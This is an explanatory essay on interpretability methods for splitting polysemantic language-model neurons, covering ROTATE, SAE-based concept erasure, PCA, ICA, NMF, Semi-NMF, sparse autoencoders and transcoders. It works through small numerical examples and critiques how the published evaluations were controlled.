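Two simpler methods failed on small samples of Gemma neurons. One repeatedly took the top 50 tokens of the neuron's direct projection as a channel and masked them, without searching for a new direction. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, well below guessing. The other was FastICA, a form of independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which data differ most from a bell curve. It scored 0.25 and 0.18 when applied to the vectors of the tokens most and least similar to w. Neither masking nor high kurtosis is therefore enough by itself to explain ROTATE's results.

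The researchers also combined each neuron's channel descriptions into a single description and compared it with descriptions based mainly on top activating text. On moderately strong activations, a judge model chose ROTATE's description over one leading method's in 63–69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, ROTATE nearly tied with another method, which also uses tokens from the direct projection.

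These wins are less impressive because the judge is told that a description should win if any of its themes explains the example, and that extra themes must not be penalised. In one winning case, ROTATE's description listed the word "the" along with ten other themes, including logins, geography and female names. Such a list covers a lot of text, and the comparison doesn't count the inputs where it wrongly predicts activity.

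### What follows from the algebra

To show that channels cause the neuron to fire, Avrahamy and colleagues removed them from the gate weights. The neuron's reading of an input x is w · x, the sum of x's entries weighted by those of w. If v has length 1, the new weights are w − (w · v)v, and the reading becomes

w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

For the 1,000 inputs that most excited a neuron, removing each input's channel with the largest v · x brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged.

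Part of this result follows from how they chose the channel. The drop in the reading is (w · v)(v · x), and they chose the channel with the largest v · x. If w · v is positive for that channel, removing it must lower the reading, and will tend to lower it more than removing the others.

Suppose that w is (3, 2) and x is (2, 0.5), so the reading is 7. We can split the plane into two perpendicular axes in many ways. Here are two arbitrary choices:

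| Direction removed | v · x | Reading left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 6 | 86% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.9 | 0.16 | 2% |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 6.84 | 98% |

In each pair, removing the direction with the larger v · x eliminates most of the reading, and removing the other has little effect. The second pair matches the reported pattern almost exactly, although nobody chose its axes for their meaning.

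The algebra doesn't fully explain the large drops, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with w, and removing it would change very little. The drops show that single channels account for much of the neuron's reading. But ROTATE's loss rewards overlap with w, so a fair control would use random directions with the same overlap and select among them by the same rule. The published comparison uses only the neuron's own channels.

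For the output weights, the researchers used Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt in which it copies words, replaced the next word's vector with the neuron's output vector, and recorded the tokens the model generated. When they removed a channel from the vector, that channel's top 50 tokens became 87–90% less frequent. When they removed a different channel, those tokens became 14–24% more frequent on average, but with a standard deviation of 55–60 percentage points.

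The design of this test also partly guarantees its result. It counts the tokens that the channel raises most, so if the channel overlaps positively with w, removing it must lower their logits in a direct projection. Patchscopes adds some evidence because the vector passes through the whole model, but the researchers had to multiply the vector by 400 to bring it to the size of an ordinary token vector. The test shows what the model can decode from the weights under these conditions, not how its predictions on normal text depend on the channel.

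### SAE features as the parts of a neuron

A weight vector can also be split into SAE latents. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, 2025) did this to delete concepts such as Harry Potter or golf from a model. They applied SAEs to each neuron's output vector, found the neurons with a large share of the concept's latents, set those latents to zero or to negative values, and wrote the rebuilt vectors back into the model.

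They used SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers, for a good reason. The output of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' output vectors o₁, o₂ and so on, each multiplied by that neuron's activation a. Reading the layer's output along a direction e therefore gives

e · (a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + …) = a₁(e · o₁) + a₂(e · o₂) + …

A direction that helps interpret the sum is therefore also a natural one for interpreting each neuron's contribution. This argument is incomplete because an SAE learns from sums of many vectors and may decompose a single vector differently.

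After the edits, Llama kept 7.7% of its original accuracy on questions about the deleted concept and 87.6% on questions about similar subjects. A method called RMU, which retrains the model, did almost as well (8.3% and 86.7%). But after further training on related text that didn't contain the answers, Llama's accuracy on the concept returned to 93.2% of its original level with RMU and only 65.4% with the SAE edits. This is evidence that the SAE edits removed some of what the weights store, but it concerns many neurons at once and doesn't show that any one of them splits cleanly. The SAE edits also depend on the SAE having a suitable latent. They worked best for concepts with clear latents, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium.

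Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE with a baseline that split gate weights using SAEs trained on the residual stream. The baseline took the 15 latents whose directions had the largest dot product with w. Gate weights never become part of the stream, so the equation above doesn't apply to them. The dot product is still a sensible way to choose latents, because it measures how strongly a feature in the stream would excite the neuron. But it ignores how often the feature occurs, so a latent that is almost never active could be near the top of the list. In the completeness test, ROTATE also had up to 50 channels to choose from for each input, while the baseline had 15 latents.

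ROTATE's lead therefore shows only that it beats this way of using an SAE, not that it beats SAEs in general. A fairer comparison would split output weights with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Such SAEs exist for both models, but the SAE comparison covers only the input side.

### Dependence on the vocabulary

A vocabulary projection assumes that directions in the middle of a model have roughly the same meaning as they do at the end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the projection is less reliable in early layers. Gemma is a partial exception because it uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them, so its residual stream starts out aligned with the vocabulary.

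A wider test of ROTATE only partly fits this pattern. In Llama, faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 and 0.71 in layer 18. In Gemma, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24. Completeness varied more, and in both models it was highest in the two layers used for the main results. In the other layers tested, it was only 0.36 to 0.44, so the main results are better than one should expect from a typical layer.

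Even in a well-aligned layer, the tokens a direction promotes may not describe what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions of what activates a latent with descriptions of what it promotes for 100 SAE latents, using only descriptions that had each passed their own test. People judged the two similar for 41% of the latents. This matters most for gate and up weights, because ROTATE selects their channels by the tokens they promote, although the role of these weights is to detect patterns in the input.

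Some neurons also have functions largely unrelated to particular tokens, such as adjusting the confidence of the model's predictions or tracking position in the text. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE can't find components of this kind when they are orthogonal to the vocabulary.

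## Can matrix factorisation find groups of neurons that act together?

Methods that split one neuron at a time can return the same feature more than once, as DUNE did with biological processes. Matrix factorisation works on a whole layer instead. It takes a table of every neuron's output for many inputs and looks for groups of neurons that are active together.

Suppose a layer has three neurons that form two groups. Neurons 1 and 2 make up group 1, which we can write as (1, 1, 0). Neurons 2 and 3 make up group 2, or (0, 1, 1). Each activation vector is then a sum of the two groups in some amounts:

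| Activation vector | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 2 belongs to both groups, so its output alone can't tell us which of them are present.

The task is to recover both the groups and the amounts from the activation vectors alone. In matrix form, A ≈ ZY, where the columns of A are the activation vectors, the columns of Z are the groups, and the columns of Y are the amounts. Without further conditions, the factorisation has infinitely many solutions, because we can multiply Z on the right by any invertible matrix and Y on the left by its inverse without changing ZY. The classical methods differ in the conditions they add.

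### What each method assumes

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average input, finds the direction along which the data vary most, and then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For our three inputs, the first two components are about (−0.52, 0.29, 0.81) and (0.63, 0.77, 0.14). Together with the average, they reconstruct the inputs exactly, and the first alone accounts for 98% of the variance. But neither component is one of the groups, and PCA can't return both groups because they are 60 degrees apart and its components must be at right angles.

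Independent component analysis (ICA) can find groups whose directions are not perpendicular, but it assumes that the amounts of each group are statistically independent, so knowing one amount doesn't help predict the other. It rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, then rotates the axes until the values along them look as little like a bell curve as possible. This works because a mixture of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than each quantity alone. Given many inputs with independent amounts, ICA could find both groups, up to sign and scale. It fails if the amounts follow bell curves, since every rotation then looks the same. Independence is also doubtful for text, where a mention of Saturday makes a mention of Sunday more likely.

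Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every weight and every amount to be zero or positive, so groups can only add to each other. In our example, the first input has a zero for neuron 3, and nothing can cancel a positive weight, so any group it uses must have a zero there too. Likewise, any group the second input uses must have a zero for neuron 1. With only two groups, the groups must be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), apart from their order and scale. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that NMF has a unique solution under certain assumptions, such as that each feature appears in at least one sufficiently pure example.

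Neurons in many language models can have negative outputs, which NMF can't handle directly. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF) therefore allows negative weights in a group, so the group can raise some neurons' outputs and lower others'. It still requires the amount of each group in an input to be non-negative.

This flexibility makes the answer less certain. The groups (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1), in amounts of (2, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 2), rebuild the same three inputs exactly. NMF would not allow the −1 in the first group, which cancels part of the second.

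### Early results with the classical methods

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, used NMF to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 Small. Separately, they clustered inputs by which neurons were on or off and labelled the clusters by reading the text. When they compared the directions with these clusters, the directions appeared largely monosemantic, while single neurons seemed highly polysemantic. They found similar directions in InceptionV1.

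This result is more convincing because it partly went against their own thesis. They argued that a direction's meaning can change with the strength of its activation, because later nonlinear steps in the network treat weak and strong activations differently. On a strong version of that view, even these directions should have mixed meanings. However, they judged the directions from plots of the most closely aligned inputs and didn't count how many were monosemantic.

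*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a benchmark in which PCA performed worse than most other methods at both steering and concept detection.

ICA also had a poor reputation, which *ICA Lens* attributes partly to the software. On a million activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, the algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting layers where about 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10.

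Annotators examined 150 random components from three language models and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested each label on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not, and found 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported. This is a much better check than reading the top examples, but without the same audit on random directions, we can't tell how much of the success is due to ICA. A comparison with PCA gives a little evidence that ICA contributes, because a few ICA components predicted properties such as a news article's topic better than the same number of PCA components did.

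The ICA components are directions in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. The study therefore supports using ICA to find readable directions, but it doesn't identify groups of neurons.

### Factoring the neurons of a language model

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied Semi-NMF to find groups of neurons in MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Multiplying a group by the layer's output weights gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream, so each group can be described by both its neurons and its effect on the rest of the model.

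The main dataset had only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each token provides one activation vector, so a layer's table probably had a few thousand columns. From these, the researchers extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 groups of neurons per layer.

The algorithm starts with random groups and random non-negative amounts, and repeats three steps:

1. With the amounts fixed, calculate the groups that rebuild the activations best. The formula is Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹, which is ordinary least squares with a small constant λ for stability.
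2. In each group, keep the largest 1% of the weights, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, keep 5%.
3. With the groups fixed, multiply each amount by √(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)).

In the last step, [X]₊ keeps only the positive entries of a matrix, and [X]₋ keeps only the absolute values of the negative ones. The division is entry by entry. If there are no negative entries, the fraction compares the group's response to the real input with its response to the current reconstruction.

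For example, suppose the input is (1, 2, 1) and the algorithm already has the right groups but starts with amounts of (2, 2). The reconstruction is then (2, 4, 2), twice the input. The values for group 1's neurons add up to 1 + 2 = 3 in the input and 2 + 4 = 6 in the reconstruction, so the group's amount becomes 2 × √(3/6) ≈ 1.41. Two more updates give 1.19 and 1.09, approaching the correct value of 1. Amounts never become negative because the rule only multiplies them by non-negative numbers.

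In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, a group with 1% of the weights contains about 143 neurons. The researchers also tried 5% and 10%. They found that 1% was best for steering in all five layers they tested, but best for concept detection in only two of six, though the differences in detection were small compared with the spread between groups. The evidence for such sparse groups therefore comes mostly from steering.

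### Do the groups detect concepts?

The amounts show which tokens use each group most. Shafran and colleagues gave these tokens and their contexts to GPT-4o-mini, which described what they had in common. One group in Llama responded to the word "resonate", another to implementing or establishing something, and a third to historical documentation.

The test of a group's description uses five generated sentences that fit it and five neutral ones. Each sentence's value is the highest cosine similarity between the group and any of the sentence's token activation vectors. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average, so a score of 0 means the averages are equal.

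More than three quarters of the groups scored above zero, but a direction unrelated to its description would do so about half the time. The average scores are more informative. In Llama, they ranged from 2.99 in the first layer, equivalent to a ratio of about 20, to 0.48 in the last, a ratio of about 1.6. Shafran and colleagues suggest that first-layer activations are easier to decompose because they have passed through less attention and so mix fewer concepts.

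Overall, the groups did about as well as latents from publicly available SAEs, and better than small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The public SAEs were trained on far broader text, and the researchers tested a random sample of their latents, which may include obscure ones. The groups came from sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, which should make them easier to describe. The small SAEs share this advantage, but they were hard to train on so little data. Weak sparsity penalties left too many latents active, and strong ones left many that never activated.

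### Steering with a group

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group of neurons as it continued the text. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations of each. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the group's concept and on how fluent it was. The researchers combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, and kept each group's best setting. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed well with human scores on 50 examples (a correlation of 0.8).

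The groups scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation vector for sentences without a concept from the average for sentences with it. Shafran and colleagues think difference-in-means picks up unrelated content in the example sentences, especially in early layers.

But the groups did not steer the model very well in absolute terms. In Llama, their average combined score, out of a possible 2, was 0.10 in the first layer and at most 0.45 in the other layers tested.

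In later layers, the descriptions for this test came from the tokens that each direction promotes or suppresses in a vocabulary projection. Amplifying a direction promotes those tokens, so some success is built into the test. This applies to all the methods, so it doesn't explain why Semi-NMF came first. But it means that a group could steer well in these layers without responding to the same concept in the input.

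### Neurons that related groups share

Groups can also form a hierarchy. To find one, Shafran and colleagues factored the groups, as if they were activation vectors, into fewer, broader groups. They repeated this step, going from 400 groups to 200, then 100, then 50. In our example, the single direction that best rebuilds the groups (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) is (1, 2, 1), which has its largest weight on the neuron the two groups share.

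In GPT-2 Small, on sentences about units of time, groups of neurons for individual days merged into broader groups, such as one for the weekend, and then into a single group for days of the week. The groups for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own.

The researchers then tested these neurons in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. Both exceptions involved neighbouring days. For example, amplifying Saturday's neurons slightly raised the logit for "Sunday".

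This specific effect on the output is some of the best evidence in the study, because merely sorting sentences by topic would not predict it. It also suggests that a neuron in many groups need not be polysemantic. Each core neuron could be described as having seven meanings, one per day, but it is simpler to say that it represents days of the week. A neuron shared by unrelated groups would still be polysemantic. The factorisation finds shared neurons in both cases, so someone has to look at the groups to tell whether they are related.

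Days of the week are an unusually tidy set, so Shafran and colleagues also built hierarchies from 873 sentences on many topics. In Llama, the broader groups also promoted an average of 46% of the tokens promoted by the narrower groups below them, compared with 5% when groups were paired at random. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorisation. However, the method chooses broader groups that can rebuild the narrower ones, so the two should overlap and promote some of the same tokens. In our example, (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.87, whatever the groups mean. Random pairs lack this built-in overlap. A stricter control would build a hierarchy from unrelated groups in the same way and measure the overlap there.

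### Choosing the number of groups and the starting point

The user has to set the number of groups in advance, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the number is right. If we ask for three groups in our example, we can rebuild everything perfectly by making each neuron its own group. In the language models, using more groups generally improved concept detection, but in one Gemma layer the scores fell. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this layer may have had fewer meaningful concepts than the number of groups they asked for.

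The result can also depend on the random starting point. Limiting the number of neurons per group doesn't fully solve this, since (1, 0, −1) uses two neurons, just like (1, 1, 0). Favouring sparse amounts would help here, because the original solution's amounts include two zeros and the alternative's include only one. But Shafran and colleagues impose sparsity only on the groups.

Random starts and two more systematic ones led to similar average scores, and starting from k-means clusters cut the average number of rounds from 3,325 to 1,484. This comparison doesn't measure how closely the groups matched, and two runs with similar scores could find different groups that are equally easy to describe.

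The largest factorisation in the study had 500 groups, far fewer than there were neurons, so the study didn't test what happens with more directions than neurons. Shafran and colleagues say that scaling up would need more engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls Semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. The DINOv2 comparison described earlier was larger, but it used images, and Semi-NMF's results were mixed.

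All four methods also use the same set of directions for every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides activation space into many regions and describes each by a centre and a few directions of its own, so a direction needs a consistent meaning only within its region.

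## How does a sparse autoencoder separate mixed neurons?

The matrix factorisations described so far looked for fewer groups than the layer has neurons. If a layer is in superposition, we need more directions than neurons, and a way to decide which few of them are active for each input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both from the activations. Like the factorisations, it describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, but training pushes most of the coefficients to zero. It calculates the coefficients with a learned rule, which is faster than solving a new fitting problem for every input.

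### Reading and rebuilding the activations

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. It processes an activation vector in three steps:

1. For each latent, the encoder calculates a weighted sum of the neurons and adds a constant, the bias.
2. A threshold, in the simplest case a ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. What remains is the latent's activation.
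3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, which has one entry per neuron, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation vector.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues write this as

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of latent activations, and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. Each row of W_enc contains one latent's input weights on the neurons, and the matching column of W_dec is the pattern that latent adds to x̂. The SAE subtracts b_dec, a fixed offset, from x before encoding and adds it back when decoding.

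### Three features on two neurons

Take the cat face, car front and dog head at 120 degrees to each other, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Give the SAE three latents, use these directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, and set all the biases to zero:

| Picture | Activation vector | Weighted sums (cat, car, dog) | After the threshold | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
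| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The readings are the same as before in this example, and the last column shows how they affect the rebuilt vector. The SAE rebuilds the vector for a cat alone exactly. When a cat and a car are both present, each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so the rebuilt vector has the right direction but half the correct length. The threshold removes interference in latents whose features are absent, but it doesn't correct the readings of latents that stay active.

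A plain weighted sum can't compute the cat latent correctly, even when each input contains only a cat, a car or a dog. The three directions add up to zero, so any latent's weighted sums for the three inputs also add up to zero. The cat latent's values should be 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

Without the threshold, the SAE could still rebuild its input perfectly. The weighted sums for a cat would give (1.5, 0), and every other input would also come back 1.5 times too long, so dividing by 1.5 would correct them all. But all three latents would respond to a picture of a cat, so accurate rebuilding alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has separated anything.

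No other weights or biases can fix the two-feature case without making the one-feature case wrong. The cat latent should equal 1 for a cat alone, for a cat with a car, and for a cat with a dog. These inputs are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which don't lie on a line. If a weighted sum plus a constant has the same value at three such points, it has that value everywhere, so the latent would also equal 1 for an empty picture.

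A slower method that searches for the sparsest combination does find the right strengths. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network can't access. An SAE has much the same structure as the network's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at recovering features.

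Interference is usually weaker in a wide layer because the directions can be closer to right angles. But some overlaps are positive, and a threshold at zero doesn't remove the interference they cause. Suppose a car of strength 1 adds 0.2 to the cat latent's reading. A bias of −0.2 cancels this, but it also lowers the reading for a cat of strength 1 from 1 to 0.8, and a car of strength 2 still gives a reading of 0.2.

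### What training rewards

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss with two parts:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The training loss has two parts. The first is the squared error in rebuilding the input. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's weight. For the picture with a cat and a car, activations of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild the input exactly, and so do activations of 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so the first, which is sparser, has the lower loss.

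Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly. But the count usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

An SAE could reduce its L1 penalty without changing the rebuilt vector by making its directions ten times longer and its activations ten times smaller. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at 1. Shrinkage, where the penalty makes activations too low, is harder to prevent. Suppose that one latent is active for a feature of strength 1, and λ is 0.2. An activation of 1 rebuilds the vector perfectly, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.2. An activation of 0.9 adds an error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.18. The total loss is then 0.19, so training favours the lower activation.

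A low loss doesn't guarantee that people can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they relied on the reconstruction error, how often the latents activate, tests on synthetic data, and reading examples.

### Why a latent has two lists of weights

A latent's decoder column, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction, can differ from its encoder row, the weights it applies to the neurons. In the earlier example with a cat at (1, 0) and a car at (0.6, 0.8), the cat latent's decoder column should be (1, 0), but its encoder row should be (1, −0.75) so that the car contributes nothing to its activation. The cosine similarity between the column and the row is 0.8.

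In a trained SAE, Bricken and colleagues found three latents that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their decoder columns were similar, but their encoder rows were less so, which helps to distinguish the three latents. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that in SAEs he trained on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

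Each latent therefore has two combinations of neurons associated with it. The encoder row shows which neurons the SAE uses to detect the feature, and the decoder column shows which neurons' outputs the feature changes. We need the decoder to see how a particular neuron splits. The SAE estimates the neuron's output by multiplying each latent's activation by that latent's decoder entry for the neuron, summing the results, and adding the background.

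### From word senses to language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method to sparse coding in neuroscience. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field represented each natural image as a sum of a few basic patterns, and the patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applies sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language-processing systems. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Under the paper's model of text, its vector is approximately an average of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If 70% of uses meant clothing and 30% meant a match, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

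They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. For one common type of word vector, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when 1,000 pairs were merged and 0.77 when 30,000 were merged.

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, because a vector can be split in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the vectors of all words together, using about 2,000 shared directions and allowing each word only a few. A direction for clothing then also has to help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket". An SAE learns its directions from many activation vectors for the same reason. The analogy is imperfect because a word vector blends all of a word's senses, while an activation vector contains only the features present in one input.

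In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used an autoencoder in place of the usual sparse-coding algorithms. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes their experiment on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered these features. This showed that the method can work when activations are sparse sums of directions, but it didn't show that language model activations have this structure.

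### Early results on the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs mainly to the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Each SAE used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, which halves the memory needed.

They scored each latent much as OpenAI had scored the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of the latent, a model predicted the latent's activations from that description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The latents scored well above principal components, random directions and the stream's own coordinates. Independent components scored about as well as the latents in layer 4. The latents' lead over the alternatives shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

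Scores can vary widely between latents even when the average is high. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so GPT-4's description of the second did not help predict its activity.

In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with the name of another person mentioned earlier. They ran the model on a version with a different name, then copied latent activations from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those from the other run. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the SAEs lost some information. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how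 poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

The results on MLP neurons were less encouraging. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. In one SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to describe, which left fewer usable latents than neurons. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more latents active.

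### Splitting a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues focused on MLP neurons, so their experiment more directly tests whether an SAE can split neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. When latents stopped activating during training, the researchers reset them to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

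Researchers first tried to train models that wouldn't need splitting, by allowing so few neurons to be active that superposition was impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and that each of four equally common features predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token with certainty but has to guess among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the mixed neuron gives better predictions.

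*Towards Monosemanticity* mostly analyzes a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored how confident he was in an interpretation of each unit, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. The maximum score was 14, and the team regarded units that scored above 8 as quite interpretable.

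He divided each unit's activations into intervals from weak to strong and rated each interval separately, to avoid judging only the strongest examples. The median rating was 12 for latent intervals, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones, so some latents may still be mixed when they activate weakly.

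A gap of 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a sample of only 162 latents and neurons. But one person, who was also an author, did all the ratings. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, or 11%, because they never or almost never activated. The layer was very narrow and trained on very varied text, so its neurons may well be more mixed than those of a larger model, and we can't infer from the median neuron's score of 0 how many neurons need splitting in other models.

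The latents also preserved much of what the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by only 21% as much as removing the layer's output did. With 131,072 latents, the figure fell to 5.5%. Both figures make the SAEs look better than they are, because removing a layer's output is an easy baseline to beat.

### Checking that the latents are not just neurons

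An SAE could get good ratings by picking out the few neurons that already responded to a single thing. Bricken and colleagues checked a few latents for this in detail, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% of those that activated it strongly.

They searched for a neuron that did the same job in three ways:

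- They looked at the 20 pieces of text that most activated each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among them, in a single example.
- They looked at the latent's decoder column. It had 27 entries of at least 0.1 in size, and the three largest were all negative.
- They found the neuron whose activity was most strongly correlated with the latent's. It responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part.

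The same neuron was the closest match for a Hebrew latent, with a correlation of just 0.1. So the SAE separated at least two languages that overlapped in this neuron. The researchers chose these latents because they were easy to check, but Nanda's replication covered all the latents in an SAE. He found that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the decoder columns, and two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

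### How later SAEs choose the active latents

Most later variants keep the encoder and decoder but change how the SAE decides which latents are active. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This controls L0, the average number of active latents, directly, so TopK doesn't need an L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage it causes. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves activations above it unchanged.

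For example, suppose that an SAE has four latents, with readings of (3, 0.4, 0.3, −1) for input A and (2, 1.8, 1.5, 0.2) for input B:

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 2, 1.8, 1.5, 0.2 |
| TopK, two per input | 3, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, four for the pair | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 0.35, 1, 1 | 3, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |

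JumpReLU also helps with the positive overlap described earlier. With a threshold of 0.3, it sets a spillover of 0.2 to zero and leaves the reading for a real cat at 1 rather than 0.8. But none of these rules corrects the readings in the triangle example, where a cat and a car together give 0.5 each, because the error is already in the weighted sums before any rule is applied.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian dolls, instead train nested groups of latents to rebuild the activations. In an SAE with 4,000 latents, the first 500 might have to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 1,000, and so on up to the full set. This encourages the early latents to stay general, so that more specific latents don't replace them in some of the cases they should cover.

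According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, JumpReLU SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity in the original comparisons, but they need more tuning than TopK SAEs. Lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Its latents therefore approximate what the layer computes, while an SAE's latents describe activations the layer has already produced. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also add to the outputs of later MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends transcoders over SAEs for studying MLP layers.

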